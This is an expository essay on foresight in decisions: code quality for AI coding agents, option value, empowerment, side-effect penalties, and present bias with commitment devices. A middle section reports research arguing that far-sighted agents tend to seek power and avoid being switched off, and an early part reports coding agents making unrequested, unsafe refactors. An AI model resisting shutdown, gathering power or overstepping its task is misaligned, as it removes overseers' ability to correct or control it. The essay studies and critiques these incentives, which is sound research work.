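*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports an association between CodeHealth scores and the number of tokens agents used to review 465 agent-written changes. The researchers recommend refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) only if it changes the code's structure and not just its score. They warn against tuning quality measures to minimize agents' token use, because the measures could then stop reflecting what makes code workable for the people responsible for it.

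Tests from earlier changes are harder to pass without doing the work, because they check what the program does. Pan and colleagues recommend, but did not test, running all of them after every change so that an agent can repair a failure while it is still easy to find. Deng and colleagues found that agents that did a moderate amount of testing scored best, and agents that edited the same files repeatedly and seldom ran tests scored worst. This is a correlation, and the better agents may simply test more sensibly.

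### Scheduled cleanup

A user can also let the agent work quickly and have the code cleaned up later. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), Codex and Claude Code, using five models between them, refactored the same code repeatedly. Complexity, the number of known warning signs and the estimated technical debt all dropped sharply after the first pass. Later passes brought only marginal gains, but the agents kept editing. They added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, which usually makes later changes harder.

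One refactoring pass is useful, but telling an agent to keep improving the code can do harm, because an agent that must refactor on every turn will change something whether or not the code needs it. A sensible schedule would trigger a cleanup only when some measure of code quality gets worse, and stop after one pass.

Agents also refactor code without being asked. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found that their bug fixes often contain unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, which makes the fixes harder to review. The paper attributes this to habits learned from training data and a poor understanding of when refactoring is needed and safe. In preliminary experiments, adding a second step to find and correct the problematic refactoring improved the fixes. Agents can therefore neglect the future by putting effort into cleanup that brings no benefit, as well as by doing too little.

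### Rewards that depend on later changes

A trainer could instead credit a change with the results of later changes, much as LaMer credits a failed attempt with the success that follows it. One agent would make a change, a second would make the next, and the first agent's reward would depend partly on whether the second succeeded.

The signal would be weak. Pan and colleagues measured an average difference of 5.6 points in the success of later tasks. Each later attempt only passes or fails, so if about half pass, a trainer would need roughly 640 attempts after each of two versions of a change to detect a difference that size with reasonable confidence (two standard errors). Training can average over many changes, so it needs less evidence for each one, but it would still need far more computation than running today's tests.

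Including the earlier tests in the reward for the current change takes far fewer resources. It penalizes an agent immediately for a failure that the next agent would otherwise inherit, so even an agent that optimizes only its immediate reward has a reason to avoid it. In the measurements by Pan and colleagues, such failures account for most of the harm to later changes. The earlier tests would not catch the problem in the scheduling program, where every test passed until someone wrote code that relied on the missing names.

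For that kind of debt, the trainer has to choose the later tasks, and that choice affects what the agent learns. Pan and colleagues found that an agent's earlier change helped most when it had already touched the functions that the next task needed. When this overlap was one standard deviation greater, the odds that the change would turn a failure into a success were 2.2 times as high. But when the agent makes the change, nobody knows which functions those will be. If a trainer always follows a Python search tool with a request for JavaScript, the agent will learn to prepare for more languages, even for users who will never want them.

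## A valley that can be dammed only once: keeping options open

In the search tool, the agent keeps a choice open by doing extra work. Waiting can also keep a choice open, but it means giving up whatever acting at once would have earned. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out the value of waiting when an action cannot be undone. The standard example is wild land that someone wants to develop.

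Suppose a dam can be built in a valley now or one period from now, and would flood the valley permanently. A dam built now earns 1 this period and 4 next period. The intact valley earns nothing this period. Next period it turns out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chance, depending, perhaps, on whether a survey finds a rare fish. A planner who waits can still build the dam after learning the valley's value, and earn 4.

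| Plan | This period | Next period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam now | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Vow never to dam | 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 | 7 |

The first two plans are equally good, but waiting beats both by 2, because the owner can keep the valley if it turns out to be precious and build if it doesn't. Someone who compares only the first two plans misses this gain. It is the option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. Economists who follow Arrow and Fisher usually call it quasi-option value.

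A chooser that counts only the present period compares a payoff of 1 from building with 0 from waiting, so it builds. A payment of just over 1 for leaving the valley alone this period stops it. Next period the survey results are available, and the chooser can decide correctly without help by picking the larger immediate payoff. The payer has to know that the results are coming and could change the decision, but not what they will be.

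A longer delay needs more payments. If the survey takes three periods and a dam would earn 1 in each of them, damming at once earns 3 + 4 = 7, the same as waiting, so a wait of more than three periods is not worth paying for. Discounting shortens the longest worthwhile wait. With a one-period delay, waiting is worth 7γ and damming now is worth 1 + 4γ, so waiting is better only if γ is above one third.

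All this assumes that whoever decides whether to build the dam receives the valley's full value. A power company that earns nothing from an intact valley would build now at any γ, because building now is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth at most 4. A longer horizon wouldn't change its decision.

### Option value without fear of risk

The figures above are plain averages, so the argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. In an older line of economics, "option value" means roughly the extra that people who dislike risk would pay to be sure of having a resource later. In the valley, though, caution favors building. The dam yields 5 for certain and waiting yields 10 or 4, so someone who cared only about the worst outcome would build.

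Dixit and Pindyck use a different option value in investment theory, and Traeger (2014) shows how it relates to Arrow and Fisher's. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning to someone who has kept the valley, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of keeping it when learning is possible. Both are 2 in the example, but they differ if damming now earns 2 this period instead of 1, which makes the total from damming 6. The survey is still worth 7 − 5 = 2 to someone who has kept the valley, but keeping the valley is now only 7 − 6 = 1 better than damming it.

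An agency that mixes up the two might see no reason to wait, because it adds the 1 to the 5 for never damming and gets 6. It should add the 2, which gives 7.

### When waiting is worth nothing

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that irreversibility, uncertainty and the chance to learn must all be present.

If the owner could remove the dam and restore the valley at a cost of c, damming now would yield an average of 8 − c/2 for any c up to 6. Waiting would be better only if restoration cost more than 2. If the valley were certain to be worth 5, waiting would yield 5, the same as the other plans. Without a coming survey, the owner would face the same averages next period, keep the valley and again get 5.

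The news must also be able to change the decision. If the valley will turn out to be worth either 10 or 6, the owner keeps it in both cases, and the survey adds nothing. When the news can change the decision, a wider spread of possible values raises the option value. With the average held at 5, a valley worth 8 or 2 gives an option value of 1, a valley worth 10 or 0 gives 2, and a valley worth 20 one time in four and 0 otherwise gives 3.

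Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that new information arrives whether or not anyone builds. A slot machine is different, because people learn about its payoffs only by playing it. If the owner could learn what a dam is worth only by building one, the value of information would favor building, or at least building something small.

The argument is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. When the owner can flood any fraction of the valley and the benefits aren't proportional to that fraction, the prospect of learning more doesn't always favor flooding less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favors flooding less under a wider range of conditions than economists had recognized, but not when people strongly resist shifting consumption between periods. A plausible reason is that such people expect what they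 learn to make them better off later, so they want to consume more now.

### Counting the places an agent can reach

Robots face the valley's problem on a smaller scale, since the way they do one task can make the next one harder. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) compares a planner that considers only the current task with one that also estimates the expected effort of later tasks. In one example, a robot must put block A in a red region and then block B in a blue one. The short-sighted planner puts a third block, F, in the blue region during the first task, and then has to move it again before the second. The other planner moves F straight to an empty white region, which takes slightly more effort at first.

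That planner has to know what tasks are likely. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure that needs no list of tasks. They call it empowerment, and it is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to what the agent senses later:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent's sensors register after those n steps, and I is their mutual information, or how much S reveals about A, in bits. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) on action sequences.

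If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent whose actions all lead to the same result has an empowerment of 0. A switch that reliably turns a light on or off gives 1 bit, and one that does the opposite of what the agent intends 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits.

On an endless square grid where the agent can stay put or move one cell in four directions, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. That is 5 cells after one step (2.32 bits) and 61 after five (5.93 bits). On a 3 × 3 grid with walls around it, the answer depends on where the agent stands:

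| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 8 cells, 3.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Center | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

A one-step agent rewarded for the two-step empowerment of the cell it enters will move from the corner to the side and then to the center. The reward makes up for some of the foresight the agent lacks. But the designer has to choose the number of steps, n, and at n = 4 every cell scores the same, so the reward gives the agent no direction.

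Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the endless grid. An immovable box lowered five-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it blocked some paths. A box the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. When the agent's sensors didn't detect the box, being able to push it added nothing, and by the same logic, an agent that can't perceive a vase loses no empowerment by breaking it.

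A 2013 review, also titled *Empowerment*, explains that empowerment measures only the effects an agent could have on the world. An agent can therefore seek empowerment without using it.

The measure also counts options without considering how much they are worth. The owner of the intact valley has two possible outcomes next period, which gives 1 bit of empowerment, and damming reduces it to 0. The loss would still be 1 bit if the valley and the dam were both certain to be worth 4, even though the option would then be worthless. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues accept a similar consequence for evolution, in which a creature in a dark place that can produce a flash its own eyes can see would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful.

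### Rewarding an agent for tasks nobody has set yet

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea of keeping options open to prevent unintended damage. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way because the reward doesn't include the vase. If the episode ends when the box arrives, even a far-sighted agent has no reason to avoid breaking it.

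Their remedy is to act as if another task, not yet known, will follow in the same room. When the agent finishes, it receives an extra reward of

β × (the average of γᴺ over possible future tasks),

where N is the number of steps it would need to complete a given task from where things now stand, and β sets how much the future counts. A task that has become impossible contributes 0. In the simplest version, every possible state of the room is equally likely to be the next goal. The agent also gets a small share of this reward, a fraction 1 − γ, at each step along the way.

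Suppose there are four possible future tasks, each five steps away, and two of them need the vase. With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the extra reward is 0.77 if the vase is intact and 0.39 if it is broken. Ignoring the small rewards along the way, the direct route, which breaks the vase, is worth 1 + 0.39 = 1.39. Going around the vase takes two more steps and is worth 0.95² × 1.77 = 1.60, so the agent goes around.

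A common alternative rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. This fails whenever the task requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette loses this whole reward when it breaks the first egg, and after that the reward gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

Rewarding future tasks has a flaw of its own, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer who will eat it. No future task can involve the dish once it is eaten, so the agent takes it off the belt. They call this interference, or departing from the default course of events for some purpose other than the current task.

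A world with two states shows how strong the temptation is. By default, state 0 turns into state 1 and can't turn back, but the agent can prevent the change. Let F₀ and F₁ be the probabilities that the next task requires state 0 or state 1. If the agent lets the change happen, only the second task remains possible. If it prevents the change, it can do the first task immediately and the second one step later. It therefore interferes whenever

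F₀ > (1 − γ)F₁.

At γ = 0.5, the agent interferes if state 0 is more than half as likely to be needed as state 1. At γ = 0.99, it interferes if state 0 is more than a hundredth as likely. An agent that looks further ahead interferes more readily because the one-step delay matters less to it.

The correction compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has done nothing since the start, and gives the agent credit for a future task only if the twin could also do it. In worlds without chance events, this replaces γᴺ with the smaller of the agent's value and the twin's. In the twin's world the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent earns nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the correction removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events, but left the general case open.

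They tested the rewards in small grid worlds. In one, the agent could walk through a vase or around it. In another, it had to move a box that blocked its path. It could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. In the last two, it collected coins among two or three boxes. The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or did avoidable damage.

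| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| The same, compared with doing nothing | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

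Only the version with the comparison did well everywhere. With three boxes, however, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network instead still caused about one side effect per episode. These worlds have a few dozen cells, so they are far simpler than a kitchen.

The comparison also has to start at the right moment. Suppose the agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door again. Comparing the agent with a twin that never opened the door gives the agent a reason to go back and shut it. Earlier methods restarted the comparison at every step, so once the door was open, they counted a broken vase as the default outcome and the agent had no reason to go back. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to define "doing nothing", which isn't obvious for an agent that is already driving a car, for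 example.

### Open options and power

Klyubin and colleagues' rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do is to seek "higher status, more power, money and control." Researchers who worry about advanced AI see a danger in this strategy. Money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that values open options in general has a reason to secure them at other people's expense.

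Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the worry in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. The measure leaves out the reward for the state itself and is scaled so that it doesn't grow with the horizon. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state from which it can choose the better of two places to stay has a power of 2/3.

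They then asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. To make "most" precise, they took any reward function and shuffled which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. They proved two main results.

If one branch of a fork contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, choosing the larger branch tends to be optimal for every discount factor γ. This condition is hard to satisfy because the copy has to match exactly.

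The other result applies much more widely but only at γ = 1, where the agent cares about its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends to go where more final conditions are possible. Being switched off is a single final condition, so the agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, an agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually avoid the ghosts, although most such goals have nothing to do with the game's score.

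An example shows how this depends on the discount factor. An agent can accept being switched off, which pays some reward r₀ at every later step. Or it can stay on, pass through a hallway that pays h, and then settle forever in the best of k rooms. Suppose all the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that staying on is better works out to

(1 − γ)/2 + γ × k/(k + 1).

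| γ | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 86% | 94% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% | 99% |

A one-step agent compares only r₀ with h, so it accepts being switched off half the time, no matter how many rooms lie beyond the hallway. Foresight makes an agent avoid the off switch, just as it makes an owner wait for the survey.

An optimal agent doesn't always benefit from having more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a choice of three final states and another leads to only two of those three. The first action gives more power, but it is better for only a third of random reward functions, because the extra state has a one-in-three chance of being the best.

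### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover agents that act perfectly and can see the full state of a finite world, while trained systems rarely do either. The theorems also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, although designers choose rewards on purpose. The researchers expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved this.

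In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption of random goals and still finds the conclusion weak. He argues that rational agents with random desires would lean toward choices that leave them more choices later, but not toward acquiring resources as such.

A deeper objection is that training a system with a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward, as Turner himself argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. If he is right, we can conclude little about trained agents from a theorem about reward-maximizing ones. Krakovna and János Kramár partly answered this objection in 2023 by assuming that a trained agent pursues some goal consistent with the rewards it saw in training. They proved that such an agent, facing an off switch in a new situation, would probably avoid being shut down. For their proof to apply, the agent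 need not perfectly optimize the designer's reward, but it must have a stable goal that it pursues in new situations, and whether training produces such agents is in dispute.

### Whose options

The danger depends on whether an incentive protects particular options or rewards having options in general. The payment for leaving the valley alone protects one specific option for the valley's owner. The chooser can keep its one-period horizon, so it gains no reason to seize anything else or to resist being replaced next period. But someone has to notice beforehand that the valley needs protecting.

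An agent that seeks its own empowerment, by contrast, needs no list of valleys, but it protects its own options, including the option not to be switched off.

Krakovna and colleagues' corrected reward lies between these two. The agent earns nothing for being able to do more than its idle twin, so the reward gives it no motive to gather power, though the current task might. But the reward uses what the agent can still do as a stand-in for what people may want later. An agent that locked everyone else out of a room and kept the key would lose almost none of this reward, because it could still get in. Attainable utility preservation, an earlier method by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, is stricter about power because it penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. MONA, which trains a one-step learner with a far-sighted overseer, instead removes the credit for control that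 would bring reward only at later steps.

A designer can also reward an agent for keeping a person's options open. Turner and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that minimized a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximized it were helpful. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied this to programming assistants. The trained assistant writes the predictable part of the code and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. The 18 participants in a study preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The study was small and the task was low-stakes, but it shows that the idea can work outside grid worlds.

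An agent that protects one person's options can reduce another's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found that in grid worlds with several people, assistants that maximized their own user's empowerment sometimes cut a bystander's influence and rewards. Maximizing the user's and bystander's empowerment together reduced the harm but left the user somewhat worse off.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent formula for the measure doesn't carry over directly to agents that interact. The formula treats everything outside the agent as a fixed channel from its actions to its sensors, but when other agents respond, the channel depends on what they choose. The designer also has to decide which parts of the future the measure covers, and so which of the person's options the agent will protect.

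## Farmers and savers: present bias and commitment devices

The owner of the valley gained by keeping a choice open, but people who expect to choose badly later can sometimes gain by giving a choice up. They may use a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts or penalizes their own later choices. For example, a saver may ask a bank to refuse withdrawals until December. An agent with a constant discount factor would never want a commitment device, so economists explain these devices with a different model of impatience.

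### A plan that reverses

The usual model comes from David Laibson's work in 1997 and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's in 1999. A person facing payoffs u₀ now, u₁ in the next period and so on values them at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ (delta) is the ordinary discount factor that earlier sections called γ. The other factor, β (beta), multiplies the value of every future payoff by the same amount, however distant the payoff is. A person with β below 1 has present bias.

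Suppose β is ½, δ is 1, and a task costs 6 in effort tomorrow and pays 8 the day after. Today the task is worth ½ × (−6 + 8) = 1, so the person plans to do it. Tomorrow it is worth −6 + ½ × 8 = −2, so they drop it, although the task hasn't changed. Ordinary discounting never produces this reversal. With a daily discount factor γ of 0.7, a payoff of 8 is worth 5.6 a day earlier, so the person rejects the task on both days, and with γ at 0.8 it is worth 6.4, so they accept on both days.

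The outcome depends on whether people know about their bias. Naive people expect to follow their plans, while sophisticated people know they will be just as biased tomorrow. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) illustrates the difference with an example adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin. Someone has to finish a report, and the burden of doing so is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday.

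Suppose a report must be written by Saturday, and the burden of writing it is 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. A person with β = ½ gives future burdens half weight. A naive person puts the report off on Thursday because Friday's burden looks like 0.75, puts it off again on Friday because Saturday's looks like 1.125, and ends up bearing 2.25. A sophisticated person sees on Thursday that they would put it off again on Friday. Waiting therefore means Saturday's burden, which looks like 1.125 and is worse than 1, so they write the report at once.

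Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. If the report is due on Friday, the sophisticated person also waits on Thursday, because Friday's 1.5 units of effort feel like only 0.75, which is less than the 1 unit needed that day. But on Wednesday, when both days are still in the future, the same person would rather put in 1 unit on Thursday than 1.5 on Friday, and would therefore welcome a Thursday deadline. A naive person has the same preference on Wednesday but sees no need for the deadline.

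Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person's cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible, while a naive person's can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With rewards, the sophisticated person can do worse. For example, a bottle of wine might be worth 1 today and 50% more each day for ten days. A naive person with β = ½ plans to wait until the tenth day but drinks it on the ninth, when it is worth 38. A sophisticated person with the same β foresees drinking it on the ninth day, so they would drink it on the eighth instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so they drink it today, when it is worth 1. If somebody locks the cellar on the ninth day only, the sophisticated person waits until the tenth and gets 58.

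### Fertilizer after the harvest

Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, tested the model on maize farmers in western Kenya. Half a teaspoon of fertilizer per plant, applied once the plants were growing, gave an estimated annual return of 52% to 85% after labor costs. Farmers could buy fertilizer by the kilogram, yet only 40% had ever used any. In an earlier trial, nearly 98% of farmers planned to use it the next season, but only 36% did. Among users, 96% to 98% bought it just before they needed it, months after the harvest had brought in money.

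In the researchers' model, many farmers are patient in some periods and impatient in others, and when patient they overestimate their chance of staying patient. Suppose fertilizer costs 10 and yields extra maize worth 14, and the trip to buy it takes effort equivalent to 0.5. A patient farmer counts later payoffs at 0.9 of their value, and an impatient one at 0.5.

After the harvest, buying at once is worth −10.5 + 0.9 × 14 = 2.10 to a patient farmer. If she is sure she will still be patient later, setting the money aside and making the trip then is worth −10 + 0.9 × 13.5 = 2.15, so she waits to gain 0.05. But if she has become impatient by then, buying is worth −10.5 + 0.5 × 14 = −3.5, and she spends the money on something else. A discount of just over 0.05 after the harvest would have been enough to make her buy at once, but getting her to buy later takes a discount of 3.5, about a third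 of the price.

The researchers worked with a charity to test this on farmers with children at 16 schools. Soon after the harvest, a field officer visited and offered fertilizer at the normal price with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in cash or maize. Buyers took 3.7 kilograms on average, for $1.92. In the first season, 45% of the farmers who got the offer used fertilizer, compared with 34% of those who didn't.

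In the second season, the researchers randomly assigned farmers to five groups. The last column gives the increase over the group with no offer, after adjusting for earlier fertilizer use and a few other differences.

| Offer | Farmers | Bought through the program | Used fertilizer | Adjusted increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free delivery, just after harvest | 179 | 39% | 38% | 16.5 points |
| Free delivery, at a time the farmer chose before harvest | 208 | 41% | 47% | 20.7 points |
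| Free delivery, months later | 135 | 20% | 33% | 9.6 points |
| Free delivery and half price, months later | 133 | 46% | 41% | 14.2 points |
| None | 102 | – | 28% | – |

Offering farmers free delivery just after the harvest, which saved them a short trip, did about as much as halving the price later. The paper's introduction describes the early offer's effect as greater, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The advantage of early over late free delivery is also uncertain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if timing made no difference.

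A large subsidy, unlike the early offer, would also lead patient farmers who needed no help to use too much fertilizer. A second half-teaspoon per plant costs $20.46 an acre and adds maize worth $11.61, so farmers lose money on it at full price but would profit from it with two thirds off.

When farmers could choose the timing, 44% asked for the visit right after harvest. A farmer who trusted their own later choices would have asked for a late visit and used the money for something else in the meantime. Contrary to the model, fertilizer use was slightly higher when farmers could choose the date. The model predicts lower use because some farmers will pick the late visit and then be impatient.

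A season after each offer, fertilizer use had returned to the comparison group's level. Duflo and colleagues expected this, since their offer changed when farmers bought fertilizer, not their patience or knowledge. Someone therefore has to repeat the offer after every harvest to sustain the effect.

### Savings accounts that stay locked

In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, which tested a commitment device with current and former customers of a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 people and offered a new account to about half of them, chosen at random. Customers who opened one chose a date or a savings target and could not withdraw money until they reached it, except in emergencies. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the only reason to choose it was the restriction on withdrawals.

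Of the 710 people who received the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This comparison includes people who were assigned to the offer but didn't open an account, so it doesn't simply reflect the habits of people who like to save. Women who had chosen more patiently about distant dates than about the present were more likely to open an account, as the theory of sophisticated present bias predicts.

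But about half of those who opened an account made no deposits after the opening payment. The large average came from a minority of account holders, who were themselves a minority of the people offered one.

### Few people sign up, and some lose

Uptake has often been even lower. In another Philippine experiment, which Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman published in 2010, smokers could deposit money in an account for six months and would lose all of it if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points.

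Laibson asked in a 2015 paper why people with present bias so rarely commit themselves, and pointed to uncertainty and the cost of commitment. In the task example, a binding promise is worth 1 today. Suppose the person has a one-in-three chance of falling ill, which would raise the effort from 6 to 12. The promise is worth ½ × (−12 + 8) = −2 if they fall ill, and ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2 = 0 on average. Committing gives up the option value of skipping the task, so even a person who understands their bias may decline to do it.

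People who only partly understand their bias can end up worse off with a commitment device than without one. Suppose someone with β = ½ believes it is 0.7. They expect the task to be worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 tomorrow, so they agree to a penalty of 0.5 for skipping it. The next day the task is worth −2 to them, so they skip it and pay the penalty.

Anett John found this pattern in a Philippine savings experiment (*When Commitment Fails*, 2020). Customers promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data suggest that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their bias. In rural India, Liang Bai and colleagues (2021) offered contracts that rewarded people with high blood pressure for keeping doctor's appointments. Many paid for a contract and then didn't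 go, and the contracts had no measurable effect on visits or health.

Choosing a commitment device isn't clear proof of self-knowledge. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered gym members contracts for going more often and, separately, contracts for going less often. About half of those who accepted the first kind also accepted the second, which suggests that some were confused or wanted to agree with whoever was asking. Some of the 44% of farmers who asked for an early visit may have done so for the same reasons.

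### Risk and poverty can look like impatience

Tannira and Bettencourt argue that much apparent impatience is sensible, because a delayed reward may never arrive and people often don't know how large that risk is.

Suppose half of all promises are safe and the other half have a 50% chance of falling through each day, and nobody can tell them apart. Then 7 tomorrow is worth 5.25 on average, so a careful person takes 6 today instead. Offered 6 in ten days or 7 in eleven, the same person chooses the 7, because either promise has about a 50% chance of being kept. These choices look like present bias, and they fit the declining discount rate that Tannira and Bettencourt derive by averaging over uncertain hazards.

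But a promise that has survived ten days is almost certainly safe, so this person still waits for the 7 when the tenth day arrives. Uncertain risk can explain impatience about the near future, but not why people abandon a plan when they have learned nothing new. Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge that they didn't derive the β kind of present bias.

Their argument about poverty bears more directly on the farmers. Near the minimum a household needs to live on, giving up a little consumption hurts a great deal. In their model, the return needed to make someone choose a given growth in consumption is

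impatience + η × growth × c/(c − m),

where c is consumption, m is the minimum, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. With impatience at 3% a year, η = 2 and growth of 2%, a wealthy person needs a return of 7%. Someone living 10% above the minimum needs 47%, although the two are equally impatient. That is close to the lower estimate of what fertilizer earns.

Buying late can also be sensible. Fertilizer loses about 20% of its price on resale, so a family that may need a doctor next month has a reason to keep its cash or maize. When the researchers asked farmers why they didn't use fertilizer, 79% said they didn't have the money.

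Poverty alone doesn't explain the results well, because the early offer left the price unchanged, and a farmer who couldn't spare $1.92 after the harvest still couldn't spare it when delivery was free. The requests for early visits are harder to interpret, because a farmer without present bias might also want to spend cash early if relatives were likely to ask for it. Duflo and colleagues tested a related idea by first buying maize from some farmers, which left them with cash, which is easier to waste than maize. Those farmers were no more eager to buy fertilizer.

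The right remedy depends on this distinction. Locking savings away helps someone who would otherwise waste the money but hurts someone who will need it. If the cause is risk or poverty, the insurance, credit and steadier incomes that Tannira and Bettencourt suggest fit better than a commitment device.

### Planning as a path

So far the remedies have been payments, penalties and locks. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, compare such remedies by drawing a project as a graph. Each point is a state of progress, each arrow is a step with a cost, and the person walks from the start to the goal. At each point, a naive person picks the route with the lowest value of

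cost of the next step + β × cost of all later steps,

takes one step and then calculates again. If there is a reward R at the goal, they quit when that lowest value exceeds βR.

In one example, a student has three weeks to do two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Finishing the course is worth 16, and β is ½, so she quits whenever the remaining work seems to take more than 8 units of effort.

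In the first week she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other two weeks, which looks like 1 + ½ × (4 + 4) = 5. In the second week, doing one project now and one later looks like 4 + ½ × 4 = 6, while leaving both until the last week looks like 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In the last week, doing both projects looks like 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course.

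If the teacher makes the first project due by the end of week two, the student can no longer put off both projects. She still prefers the plan that looks like 6 to quitting. A week later she faces 4, does the second project and passes. The deadline works by removing a choice, but a bonus of a little over 1 for handing in a project in week two would also have been enough to change her choice between 6 and 5.5.

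Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing a route can succeed where rewards along the way fail, with the same total reward. Their example has β = ¼ and a total reward of 52, and the same thing happens with the following illustrative costs. A sophisticated student must do research (7), write a draft (9) and revise it (13). After the research she can also spend a day tidying her notes (3), which doesn't reduce the other costs. Until she receives the reward of 52, she values it at 13.

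| Decision | Looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise, or quit | 13 | she revises, but only just |
| Draft now | 9 + ¼ × 13 = 12.25 | |
| Tidy notes first | 3 + ¼ × (9 + 13) = 8.5 | she tidies |
| Start, knowing she will tidy | 7 + ¼ × (3 + 9 + 13) = 13.25 | she doesn't start |
| Start, if she can't tidy | 7 + ¼ × (9 + 13) = 12.5 | she starts and finishes |

A supervisor who wants to reward her immediately for drafting has to take the money from the 52. But with anything less than the full 52 she would quit before revising, because 13 is exactly a quarter of 52. A rule against tidying solves the problem at no cost.

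With a reward budget of 53 instead of 52, the student starts, tidies her notes and finishes. A naive student, who doesn't expect to tidy her notes, would start and finish even with 52. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in some projects, rewards along the way must total almost twice as much as the single final reward that would be enough if the right routes were removed.

A larger reward can also leave a sophisticated person worse off. Suppose β is ½ and a first step costs 3, after which the person can finish at once for 3 or put it off and finish for 5. With a reward of 9, they start and finish at once, because they know that if they put it off they would never finish at a cost of 5. With a reward of 10, they would put off finishing, and because they expect that delay, they don't start. With a reward of 11, they start, put it off and finish late at a cost of 5.

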